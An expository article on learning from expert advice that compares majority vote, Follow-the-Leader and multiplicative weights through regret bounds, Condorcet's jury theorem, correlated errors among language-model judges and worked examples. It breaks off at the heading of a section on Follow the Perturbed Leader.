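# Follow-the-Leader, majority vote and multiplicative weights: three baseline rules for learning from expert advice

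## How prediction with expert advice works and how regret is measured

Prediction with expert advice is a model of repeated decision-making from the theory of machine learning. In every round, a learner receives predictions from several experts, makes its own, and then finds out which predictions were right. An expert is any source that gives a prediction every round, such as a weather forecaster, a computer model, or a fixed rule like "always say rain". None of the experts is guaranteed to be good, so the learner has to decide how much to trust each one based only on their records.

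Three simple rules serve as baselines. Majority vote counts every expert equally, regardless of past performance. Follow-the-Leader (FTL) copies whichever expert has the best record so far. Multiplicative weights (MW) gives every expert a weight and shrinks it by a constant factor for each unit of loss. These ideas are decades old and still in use. For example, *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) uses MW in a setting where many servers each hold a part of every expert's loss.

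### The protocol

A fixed group of N experts advises the learner for T rounds. T is the horizon. Every round runs in the same order:

1. Each expert announces a prediction.
2. The learner, having heard all of them, makes its own prediction.
3. The outcome arrives.
4. The learner and every expert each receive a loss, which is a penalty between 0 and 1.

With yes/no outcomes, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It can also be fractional. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance on a day when it rains might have a loss of 0.3.

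The fourth step is more generous than it looks. The learner sees the loss of every expert, including the ones it ignored, so it can keep a complete record for all N of them. The usual name for this is full information. Woodruff and Zhou contrast it with bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the expert it followed and has to spend some rounds trying out the others. FTL and MW as described here need full information. (Majority vote needs no feedback at all.)

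The protocol does not specify where the outcomes come from. In the stochastic setting, each round's losses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so an expert's past record is evidence about its future. In the worst-case setting, the losses may be any sequence, including one that an opponent picks to hurt the learner. If the learner chooses among the experts at random, the opponent must fix the losses before the draw. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, still let the losses depend on the probabilities the learner is about to use.

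### Loss, the best expert and regret

Add up an expert's losses over all the rounds and the result is its total loss. Write L_i for the total loss of expert i, and L* for the smallest of these N totals. The best expert is the one whose total is L*. This is a judgment in hindsight, and nobody knows during the game who the best expert will turn out to be. The learner's regret is then

Regret = (learner's total loss) − L*.

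A learner that makes 130 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, while the best expert makes 110, has a regret of 20.

Regret measures the learner against the best expert because a simple count of mistakes, which amounts to measuring against a perfect predictor, depends on both the learner's skill and the difficulty of the problem. For example, a learner that gets 500 out of 1,000 fair coin flips wrong has not predicted badly, since no method would reliably have done better.

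Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, motivates regret with a game in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round and its loss is the squared error. Suppose the numbers are drawn independently from a known distribution with variance σ². The best strategy is to guess the mean every round, which gives an expected loss of σ²T over T rounds. It makes sense to subtract that amount from the learner's loss, because no strategy could have avoided it. But σ²T is also the expected loss of the best single guess repeated in every round, and we can compare the learner with the best fixed guess on any sequence of numbers, without assuming a distribution. The regret is the learner's loss minus the loss of that guess. In prediction with expert advice, the N experts take the place of the fixed guesses.

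When the losses come from one fixed distribution, always following the same expert is the best policy among those that follow one expert at a time. This may not be true for an arbitrary sequence, where one expert could be excellent in the first half and useless in the second. Orabona concedes that a single fixed competitor is then a less obvious choice, but keeps it for most purposes because it is simpler and still informative. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, also analyse a variant that competes with a changing sequence of experts, allowing extra mistakes for every change.

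Regret also depends on how good the experts in the pool are. If the best expert is wrong 45% of the time, a learner with zero regret is wrong 45% of the time too. Adding an expert can only lower L* or leave it unchanged, so the same predictions have higher regret if the new expert beats the previous best.

Regret can be negative, because it compares the learner with the best single expert, and a combination of experts can do better than any of its members. For example, suppose there are three experts who take turns being wrong, with exactly one wrong in each round. Over 300 rounds, each expert makes 100 mistakes. The majority is right every time, so majority vote has a total loss of 0 and a regret of −100.

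The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that regret divided by T shrinks towards zero (or below). If regret grows like √T, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and about 100 after 10,000, so regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If regret grows in proportion to T, regret per round stays the same however many rounds the learner plays. Some papers include the division by T in the definition of regret. Woodruff and Zhou do this, so a regret of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds in their convention is a regret of 100 in the one above.

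### The three rules, exactly

Under majority vote, the learner predicts what most experts predict. If the experts split evenly, it tosses a fair coin and so is wrong with probability 1/2.

**Follow-the-Leader.** In each round the learner copies the expert with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds. Ties are common early on, since every expert starts with a total of zero, so the learner needs a convention for handling them. One option is to take a vote among the tied leaders and count an even split as half a mistake. Under this convention FTL begins as majority vote. In *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) instead spread the learner's weight uniformly over the tied leaders. The learner's loss is then the leaders' average loss, which equals its expected loss from following one of them at random. The two conventions can give different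 total losses on the same data.

**Multiplicative weights** starts every expert with a weight of 1. After each round, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where loss is that expert's loss in the round and the learning rate η sets how much a loss reduces the weight. An expert with total loss L so far therefore has weight e^(−ηL). With yes/no predictions, each mistake multiplies the expert's weight by e^(−η), which halves the weight when η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

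Only the ratios between weights matter, and the ratio between two experts' weights depends only on the difference between their total losses. If each mistake halves an expert's weight, an expert with three more mistakes than another has one eighth of the other's weight, whether the totals are 3 and 0 or 403 and 400. At η = 0.1, it has 74% of the other's weight.

There are two ways to turn the weights into a prediction. Weighted majority, the deterministic version for yes/no predictions, picks the side with more total weight. Littlestone and Warmuth allow any way of breaking a tie; if a coin toss decides, it is natural to count half a mistake. Hedge, which Freund and Schapire introduced, divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, and the learner follows a single expert drawn at random with the resulting probabilities. The expected loss in a round is the average of the experts' losses,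 weighted by those probabilities.

A learner that can make fractional predictions does not need the random draw. It can predict the weighted average of the experts' predictions instead. If the loss is the distance between the forecast and a yes/no outcome coded as 0 or 1, the learner's loss equals the Hedge loss exactly. For squared error and other convex losses, it is the same or lower.

### One family, with a trap in it

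At the extremes of its learning rate η, MW comes close to the other two rules. At η = 0, every expert keeps a weight of 1 whatever its losses, which is close to a majority vote. As η grows, the weight concentrates on the experts with the lowest total loss, and in the limit η → ∞ the leaders hold all of it. De Rooij and colleagues therefore define FTL as Hedge with an infinite learning rate. Choosing between the rules is largely a matter of choosing how much past losses should reduce an expert's weight. An intermediate choice is useful because a suitable η gives MW a regret guarantee for every possible sequence of losses.

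Setting the factor for a mistake to exactly zero, rather than letting it approach zero, gives a different rule, the halving algorithm, which permanently discards an expert after one mistake. Once every expert has made a mistake, all the weights are zero and the learner has no expert to follow. FTL always has a leader because it only compares the experts with each other.

Setting η = 0 gives every expert equal weight, but this is majority vote only if the learner takes a vote. If it samples an expert with equal probabilities, as Hedge does, its expected loss is the average loss of the experts, which can be very different from the loss of the vote. Suppose there are 101 experts and exactly 50 of them are wrong in every round. The vote is never wrong, while the sampling learner is wrong in about 49.5% of rounds. If 51 experts are wrong in every round instead, the vote is always wrong, but the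 sampling learner's error rate rises only to about 50.5%.

Over all rounds, majority vote loses at most twice as much as the average expert, because whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the experts are wrong, and the average expert's loss in that round is at least one half. There is no such bound in the other direction, since the average expert can lose nearly half of all rounds while the vote loses none. The same argument works with unequal weights, so weighted majority loses at most twice as much as Hedge when both use the same weights. A result about "equal weights" or "multiplicative weights" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the learner voted or sampled.

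### Five rounds by hand

In this example, three experts, A, B and C, make yes/no predictions over five rounds. Follow-the-Leader (FTL) breaks ties by a vote among the leaders. After each round, weighted majority halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. The last three columns show the learner's mistake counts.

| Round | A | B | C | Weights before the round (A, B, C) | Majority vote | FTL | Weighted majority |
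|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 1, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | 1, ½, ¼ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | ½, ½, ¼ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 5 | right | right | right | ½, ¼, ⅛ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total mistakes | 1 | 2 | 3 | | 2 | 2½ | 3 |

The best expert is A, so L* = 1. Majority vote, which learns nothing, has the lowest regret at 1, compared with 1.5 for FTL and 2 for weighted majority.

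Much of the loss comes from round 3. A leads after being right twice, so FTL copies A in the one round that A gets wrong. Weighted majority makes the same mistake because A's weight of 1 exceeds the combined ¾ of B and C. In round 4, A and B are tied for the lead and disagree, which adds half a mistake to FTL's total. Weighted majority gives A and B ½ each, so C, the worst of the three experts, decides the vote with its weight of ¼ and is wrong.

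Some of these results depend on small choices in the set-up. For any η below about 0.48, B and C together outweigh A in round 3, and weighted majority makes 2 mistakes, the same as majority vote. For any larger finite η, it makes 3, because C's weight in round 4, however small, breaks the tie between A and B. Weighted majority matches FTL's 2½ mistakes only when η is infinite, which makes C's weight exactly zero.

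The timing of the updates also matters. Littlestone and Warmuth prove their bounds both for a version that updates the weights every round and for one that updates them only after the learner makes a mistake. In the second version, the weights before round 3 are 1, ½ and ½, which is a tie, and the five-round total can be anything from 1 to 3 depending on how ties are broken.

Sampling gives different totals from the same weights:

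| Learning rate | Vote by weight | Sample by weight (expected mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | 2 (majority vote) | 2 (average expert) |
| η = ln 2 | 3 (weighted majority) | 2.09 (Hedge) |
| η = ∞ | 2.5 (FTL, leaders vote) | 2.17 (FTL, random leader) |

The two 2s in the top row are a coincidence of this example.

Five rounds are too few for a learning rule to benefit, because it makes its extra mistakes while the records are still short and the game ends before it can use what it has learned. When the same five rounds are played 20 times, for 100 in total, majority vote goes from the fewest mistakes of the three rules to the most. A leads permanently after the first block, so from then on FTL and weighted majority make only A's mistakes, one per block. They finish with 21.5 and 22 mistakes, against A's 20. Majority vote keeps making two mistakes per block and finishes with 40. Its regret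 grows from 1 to 20, while the regret of FTL stays at 1.5 and that of weighted majority at 2. The repetition favors the learning rules, since it makes A's early record a reliable guide to its later one.

### Where the ideas came from

Orabona traces the concept of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, and the name to John Milnor in the same year. Savage disliked the word as "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan extended the concept to repeated games and gave a randomised strategy whose expected average regret approaches zero over time. Thomas Cover worked out the case of two experts in 1965, including the lowest regret that any method can guarantee over a long game. In computer science, Littlestone and Warmuth published the first versions of weighted majority in 1989, and Volodya Vovk introduced the expert setting in 1990. Freund and Schapire then extended the method from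 counting mistakes to any bounded loss. They motivated it with a gambler who, tired of losing at the races, splits his stakes among his friends according to how well each is doing. He hopes to end the season nearly as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend.

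## Majority vote: counting every expert equally

Majority vote ignores the experts' records, so it does not learn which experts to trust. The case for it rests on a result that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and they make their mistakes independently, then a majority is more reliable than any one of them, and adding voters makes it more reliable still.

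### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns an odd number N of experts who answer a yes/no question. It has two main assumptions:

- Every expert is right with the same probability p, and p is above ½.
- The experts' errors are independent, so one expert's mistake carries no information about whether the others are wrong too.

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the probability that the majority is right as

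P_N = Σ C(N, h) p^h (1 − p)^(N−h), summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to h = N.

Each term is the probability that exactly h experts are right. Under the two assumptions, P_N rises with N and approaches 1. P_N instead falls towards 0 if p is below ½, and stays at ½ if p is exactly ½.

If three experts are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For five experts who are each right 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 68.3%.

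| Number of experts | p = 55% | p = 60% | p = 70% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 64.8% | 78.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 68.3% | 83.7% | 94.2% |
| 11 | 63.3% | 75.3% | 92.2% | 98.8% |
| 101 | 84.4% | 97.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Adding two experts to an odd panel makes the majority more likely to be right. The new experts can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote and both side with the minority. This corrects a wrong majority more often than it overturns a right one, in the ratio p to 1 − p, which is three to two for experts who are each right 60% of the time. Very large panels are almost always right because, by the law of large numbers, the share of experts who are right settles close to p, which is above one half.

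The vote can therefore beat all of its members, which makes its regret negative. Over 1,000 rounds with three 70% experts, the vote makes about 216 mistakes and each expert makes about 300. The luckiest of the three makes about 288 on average, so the vote's expected regret is about −72.

In the stochastic setting, a rule that copies one expert per round cannot have negative expected regret. Whichever expert it copies, its chance of a mistake in that round is at least as high as the most accurate expert's, and L* is on average no higher than that expert's total. This applies to Hedge, which samples one expert, and to Follow-the-Leader whenever it has a single leader. Weighted majority starts out as a vote, but with a fixed learning rate it gradually loses the advantage of voting. Chance differences between the experts' totals keep growing until one expert usually outweighs the other two combined,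 so learning makes the predictions worse in this pool.

In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) criticize the standard methods for learning from expert advice for converging to the best single expert, even when a committee would do better than any of its members.

### Unequal accuracy

Suppose that one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, still with independent errors. The vote is right if the 90% expert is right and at least one of the others agrees (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756), or if the 90% expert is wrong and both of the others are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036). The vote is therefore right 79.2% of the time, which is better than a 60% expert but much worse than following the 90% expert alone.

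Adding more 60% experts fixes this only slowly. With four of them beside the 90% expert, the vote's accuracy falls slightly, to 78.6%. It then rises as more are added, but only just exceeds 90% once there are 32. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better.

Part of the theorem still holds when some experts do worse than chance. As a panel of independent experts grows, the probability that the vote is right approaches 1 if their average accuracy stays above ½ by a fixed margin. In small panels, the average is a poor guide to how often the vote is right. Grofman and colleagues give the example of one expert who is always right and two who are right 28% of the time. Their average accuracy is 52%, but the vote is right only 48.2% of the time, because the two weak experts outvote the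 perfect one whenever both are wrong.

One remedy is to let only some of the experts vote, still with equal weight. Liu and Etesami prove that the best equal-vote committee always consists of the most accurate experts, down to some cutoff. In the 90/60/60 pool, the best committee is the most accurate expert alone.

### The best vote when the accuracies are known

A more flexible remedy is to give the experts unequal votes. If we know how accurate each expert is and their errors are independent, we can calculate the best weights directly.

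Let p_i be expert i's accuracy, and assume that it is the same whether the right answer is yes or no. If the answer is yes, the experts who voted yes are right and the others are wrong. The probability of seeing these particular votes is then the product of p_i over the yes voters times the product of (1 − p_i) over the no voters. If the answer is no, the roles swap. Dividing one probability by the other gives

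(product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over the yes voters) ÷ (product of p_i/(1 − p_i) over the no voters).

If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the learner should predict yes when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The optimal rule is therefore a weighted vote in which expert i has weight

w_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i)),

the logarithm of the expert's odds of being right. If one answer was more likely from the start, the logarithm of its prior odds goes on its side of the scale. The result has several discoverers. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, credit the proof to an earlier one by Shapley and to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

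In the 90/60/60 pool, the 90% expert has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Each 60% expert has a weight of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Together the two have a weight of only 0.81, so they never overrule the 90% expert, and the optimal vote always follows that expert. In a larger pool, five 60% experts who all disagreed with the 90% expert would still lose, but six would win.

An expert who is right exactly 50% of the time has a weight of zero. Below 50%, the weight is negative, so the rule counts the expert's vote for the other side. This makes an expert who is usually wrong as useful as one who is usually right.

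The same formula gives the strongest argument for majority vote. When the experts are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and no other way of combining their votes is better on average than a plain majority, even for someone who knows the accuracies exactly.

The accuracies need not be identical either. With three experts, equal votes are optimal as long as the largest weight is no more than the sum of the other two. In Shapley and Grofman's examples, a simple majority is optimal for accuracies of 70%, 65% and 60%, but if the 65% expert drops to 55%, the 70% expert should decide alone. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for panels in general.

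The table below compares the rules in several pools of experts whose errors are independent. The last column is the vote's expected number of mistakes in 1,000 rounds minus that of the most accurate expert.

| Experts' accuracies (%) | Best expert | Majority vote | Optimal weighted vote | Extra mistakes by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70 | 70% | 78.4% | 78.4% | −84 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60% | 68.3% | 68.3% | −83 |
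| 70, 65, 60 | 70% | 71.9% | 71.9% | −19 |
| 70, 60, 55 | 70% | 67.3% | 70.0% | +27 |
| 90, 90, 60, 60, 60 | 90% | 87.7% | 92.7% | +23 |
| 90, 60, 60 | 90% | 79.2% | 90.0% | +108 |

In the pool with two 90% experts, also from Shapley and Grofman, the best rule follows the two strong experts when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they disagree. This rule is five percentage points more accurate than the plain vote and almost three points more accurate than the best expert.

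All of this assumes the learner knows the experts' accuracies. In practice it would have to estimate them from the experts' records, and with short records the estimates may be bad enough that equal votes do better.

### Correlated errors

The accuracy of a majority vote depends at least as much on how the experts' mistakes overlap as on how often each expert is right. Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time. If no two are ever wrong in the same round, the vote is always right. If their mistakes always come in pairs, two experts are wrong together in 45% of rounds, and the vote is right only 55% of the time.

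Experts who vote in secret and never communicate may still not be independent, because they may rely on the same evidence, learn the same methods or work under the same distracting conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences "common causes" and notes that the resulting correlations are usually positive, so when one expert is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

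Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show how this changes Condorcet's theorem. In their model, the truth affects the evidence, which affects the votes. All jurors see the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading, and they interpret it independently and usually well. A larger jury is more likely to find the best interpretation of the evidence. That interpretation is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the jury's accuracy converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

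Suppose, for example, that the evidence points to the truth in 90% of rounds, and each expert interprets it correctly 75% of the time. An expert is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, because an expert who misreads misleading evidence gets the right answer. Individually, these experts are as accurate as the 70% experts above.

| Number of experts | Independent errors | Shared evidence |
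|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 87.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

The two columns hardly differ for three experts, but the shared-evidence panel's accuracy can never exceed 90%. In the misleading rounds, each expert is right only a quarter of the time, so adding experts makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The correlation between any two experts' errors is only about 0.11, which would be easy to miss in a short record.

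Real panels can be much more correlated than this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families classify pairs of sentences, for example by whether one contradicts the other. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics:

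effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation).

For nine judges, the formula gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the result above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. The vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error profiles.

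Each of Kohli's three main datasets has 1,000 items, so the accuracies convert directly into regret. The vote's regret against the best single model in hindsight was −2 on the main dataset, 65 on the second and 25 on the third. Almost none of the negative regret that Condorcet's theorem predicts remained.

The answer key may make the correlation look stronger than it is. A third of the items were those on which the human annotators disagreed most. If the human majority picked a doubtful label, nine models that sensibly chose another would all be marked wrong. This probably does not explain all of the correlation, since Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, which was to choose the better of two responses.

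Kohli also concludes that the bottleneck is the correlation rather than the method of combining votes. Established methods, including weighting by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the independent simulation, even when given the right answers. But on the second dataset the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 percentage points, almost half of the 14-point gap, so copying that model would have helped far more than reweighting the panel did.

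*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers a person who puts the same question to several AI systems and sees all the answers. The paper analyses Condorcet's model of independent, equally accurate voters and includes some simulations of correlated voters. It contains no data from AI systems, and its results apply equally to jurors or sensors.

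The paper's main question is how often the user will see a split, meaning at least two votes on each side. As the panel grows, splits become nearly certain, even though the majority is almost always right. With 20 independent advisers at 90% accuracy, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel splits in about 61% of cases. If advisers are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to split than to have a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 advisers.

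Disagreement therefore doesn't mean the vote is failing, and too little of it may be a warning. In one simulation of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time, making them correlated instead of independent reduced splits from about 95% of cases to 63% and raised the chance that all 14 were wrong from about 5 in 100 million to 1.5%. Easy questions and unequal accuracies can also reduce the number of splits, so few splits don't prove that the advisers are correlated.

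Positive correlation between experts' errors does not always make the vote less accurate. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, three advisers are all right together 50% of the time, all wrong together 20% of the time, and split two to one in favour of the right answer the remaining 30%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are strongly correlated, yet the vote is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for independent advisers. The vote fails only when more than half of the experts are wrong together, and the correlation between pairs does not determine how often that happens.

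### Why equal votes have no regret guarantee

If each round's losses come from one fixed distribution, majority vote has the same error rate in every round, because the rule doesn't depend on past rounds. The most accurate expert's error rate is also constant, so any difference between the two makes regret grow in proportion to T.

With three independent 70% experts, the vote's regret keeps falling. In the 90/60/60 pool, the vote is wrong in 20.8% of rounds and the best expert in 10%, so the regret is about 108 after 1,000 rounds and 1,080 after 10,000, even though it is soon obvious from their records which expert to follow.

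In the worst case, majority vote has regret T, the largest value possible. This happens, for example, when one expert is always right and two are always wrong, because the vote loses every round while L* is zero. Majority vote still loses at most twice as much as the average expert, but this bound is not useful when the average expert is often wrong.

Better weights would not remove the problem if they stayed fixed. For any positive weights, the problem arises if the expert with the smallest weight is right in every round and all the others are wrong. The others hold at least half of the total weight, so the weighted vote is wrong every time, or at best tied, and its regret is at least T/2. This applies even to the log-odds weights, which are optimal only if the accuracies used to compute them are correct. To guarantee sublinear regret on every sequence, a rule has to change how much each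 expert counts as the losses come in.

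## Follow-the-Leader: trusting the best record so far

Follow-the-Leader (FTL) makes this change as abruptly as possible by giving all the learner's trust to the current leader. In the examples below, FTL breaks ties by picking one of the leaders at random, except where noted.

### The case for the best record

If the experts' reliability is stable, the one with the best record is the natural guess for the best expert. Suppose two experts make independent errors at rates of 30% and 40%, and the learner has no idea which is which. Each mistake of difference between their records multiplies the odds that the leader is the better expert by (0.4 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 1.56. If one expert has made three fewer mistakes than the other, the odds that it is better are therefore about 3.8 to 1, a probability of 79%. A longer record with the same difference gives the same odds.

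In *On Minimaxity of Follow the Leader Strategy in the Stochastic Setting*, Kotłowski proves a general version of this. Each expert is either right or wrong in each round and errs at its own fixed rate, independently of the other experts and of earlier rounds. Among all rules whose decisions don't depend on how the experts are numbered, FTL has the lowest expected regret, whatever the error rates are. Even a learner who knew the list of error rates, but not which expert had which, could not improve on it. The theorem covers only learners that follow one expert at a time, so it does not conflict with the advantage of voting among equally good experts.

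With fractional losses, plain FTL is no longer optimal in this sense. Kotłowski restores the result by replacing each loss with a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability equal to the loss, and running FTL on the tosses.

FTL also has nothing to tune. It keeps one running total per expert and needs no learning rate or advance knowledge of the horizon T. Orabona points out that this matters because the learner sees the data only once, so it cannot rerun the game with several settings and keep the best.

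### The be-the-leader lemma

The standard analysis of FTL starts with a rule that, in each round, follows the expert who will be leading once that round's losses are included. Nobody could use this rule, because it requires knowing the losses in advance. By the be-the-leader lemma, which Orabona credits to Hannan's 1957 paper, its total loss is at most L*.

To prove it, let L*_t be the lowest total loss of any expert after t rounds, so that L*_0 = 0 and L*_T = L*. An expert who leads after round t has a total loss of L*_t, and its total before that round was at least L*_(t−1), the lowest of any expert at that point. Its loss in round t is therefore at most L*_t − L*_(t−1). Over all T rounds, these differences sum to L*_T − L*_0 = L*.

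FTL does the same thing one round late, since it follows the expert who was leading before the round. The delay costs nothing as long as the lead stays where it is. De Rooij and colleagues use this to prove that

FTL's regret ≤ the number of times the lead changes.

A round counts as a change if an expert who was leading before it, alone or in a tie, is no longer leading after it. The first round always counts as one. In a round without a change, every previous leader still leads, so they all had the same loss, L*_t − L*_(t−1), which is the increase in the lowest total. FTL has this loss too, so its regret does not grow. In a round with a change, FTL loses at most 1 and the lowest total does not fall, so the regret grows by at most 1.

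In the earlier five-round example with experts A, B and C, the lead changes twice, in round 1 when B and C drop out of the opening three-way tie, and in round 4 when B drops out of a tie with A. Playing the same five rounds 20 times adds no further changes, so the bound is 2 for all 100 rounds. The actual regret was 1.5.

This makes FTL excellent whenever the lead stops changing, as it does in the stochastic setting if one expert has a lower expected loss than the rest. The lemma and the bound assume nothing about how the losses are generated, and the leader need not be much better than the others. De Rooij and colleagues give a sequence in which one expert's losses run 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the other's run 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. After 1,000 rounds the totals are 501 and 499. The second expert has led since round 1, so FTL's regret is only ½, which comes entirely from the tie at the start.

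### Predicting a number under a curved loss

FTL can also have low regret when the leader changes in every round, provided that the changes get smaller over time. This happens in the number-guessing game with squared error, where every number between 0 and 1 is an expert. FTL predicts the leader, the number with the lowest total squared error so far, which is the average of the past outcomes.

The be-the-leader lemma bounds FTL's regret by the sum, over all rounds, of the old leader's loss minus the new leader's loss. When predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the outcome of round t moves the average by at most 1/t, and moving a prediction changes its squared error by at most twice the distance moved. Round t therefore adds at most 2/t to the regret. Since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T is at most 1 + ln T, the total is at most 2 + 2 ln T, or about 20 after 10,000 rounds. Orabona uses slightly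 looser arithmetic and states the bound as 4 + 4 ln T. Both bounds hold for every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary sees each prediction before choosing the outcome.

The same argument works for any strongly convex loss, which is one that curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) gives a regret bound of

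(2G²/α)(1 + ln T),

where α measures the minimum curvature and G is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the prediction. For squared error on the interval from 0 to 1, both are 2, and the formula gives Orabona's 4 + 4 ln T.

The curvature is essential. Under absolute error, the leader is the median of the past outcomes instead of their average. If the outcomes are zeros and ones in nearly equal numbers, two more outcomes can move the median from 0 to 1, however long the record is. A learner choosing among experts has the same problem, because its expected loss is a weighted average of the experts' losses and has no curvature in the weights. FTL can therefore jump from one expert to another at any time.

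### Always one round late

A small change to the favorable sequence of 1s and 0s makes FTL fail almost completely. Expert A's losses become ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, while expert B's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

| Round | A's total before | B's total before | FTL follows | A's loss | B's loss | FTL's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | either | ½ | 0 | ¼ (expected) |
| 2 | ½ | 0 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
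| 3 | ½ | 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1½ | 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1½ | 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2½ | 2 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A's half-point loss in round 1 puts B ahead, so FTL follows B in round 2, and B fails. A then leads by half a point, so FTL follows A in round 3, and A fails. The lead changes every round, and from round 2 on FTL always follows the expert who is about to fail.

After 1,000 rounds, A has a total loss of 499.5 and B has 500. FTL has a total loss of 999.25, so its regret is 499.75, almost T/2. A learner that tossed a coin between A and B every round would have an expected regret of 0.25.

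FTL's regret is linear even without the initial ½. If A's and B's losses simply alternate between 1 and 0, the experts are tied before every odd round, where FTL loses ½ on average. It then loses 1 in every even round, so its regret is T/4.

These losses look contrived, but Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, describe a case where similar losses could occur. Adaptive Huffman coding is FTL applied to data compression, since it always uses the code that would have been shortest for the text so far, and a file may well contain a long run of 010101….

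FTL fails here because it is unstable. In the table, the two experts' total losses never differ by more than ½, so by round 1,000 their records are practically identical. One more loss changes these totals by a fraction of a percent, yet it makes the learner switch entirely from one expert to the other. Under squared error, one more round would move FTL's prediction by at most a thousandth.

### What FTL still guarantees

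FTL does have a worst-case guarantee for yes/no losses, although it is weak. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, prove that FTL makes at most

N·L* + N − 1

mistakes on any sequence, here with ties going to the expert listed first.

The proof follows the group of experts tied for the fewest mistakes. Suppose each of them has made 3. Whenever FTL makes a mistake, the expert it followed moves from 3 mistakes to 4 and so leaves the group with 3. That group has at most N members, so the lowest total rises to 4 after at most N such mistakes. FTL therefore makes at most N mistakes for each increase in the lowest total, and there are L* increases. After the last increase it can make at most N − 1 more, because at least one expert finishes with exactly L* mistakes.

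With four experts, the best of whom makes 5 mistakes, the bound is 4 × 5 + 3 = 23 mistakes. It can't be lower: if in each round only the expert that FTL follows is wrong, FTL works its way through the four experts in order, and after 23 rounds it has made 23 mistakes while the experts have made 6, 6, 6 and 5. (An opponent can do this to any deterministic rule that follows one expert at a time.)

The usefulness of this bound depends on how good the best expert is. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound, so 23 mistakes is an excellent result over 10,000 rounds. With four experts, FTL makes at most 3 mistakes if the best expert is perfect. If the best expert is wrong in 10% of 1,000 rounds, the bound is 403 mistakes. If it is wrong in 25% of them, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and is useless.

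Breaking ties at random helps considerably, because when one of the tied leaders errs, the learner errs only with the probability that it picked that leader. Blum and Mansour show that the expected number of mistakes falls to at most ln N + (1 + ln N)L*, which is about 13.3 in the example with four experts. This bound still allows more than twice as many mistakes as the best expert makes, so the regret can still grow in proportion to T. Random tie-breaking also doesn't help when one expert leads by a small margin, as in the table above.

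### Follow the Perturbed Leader

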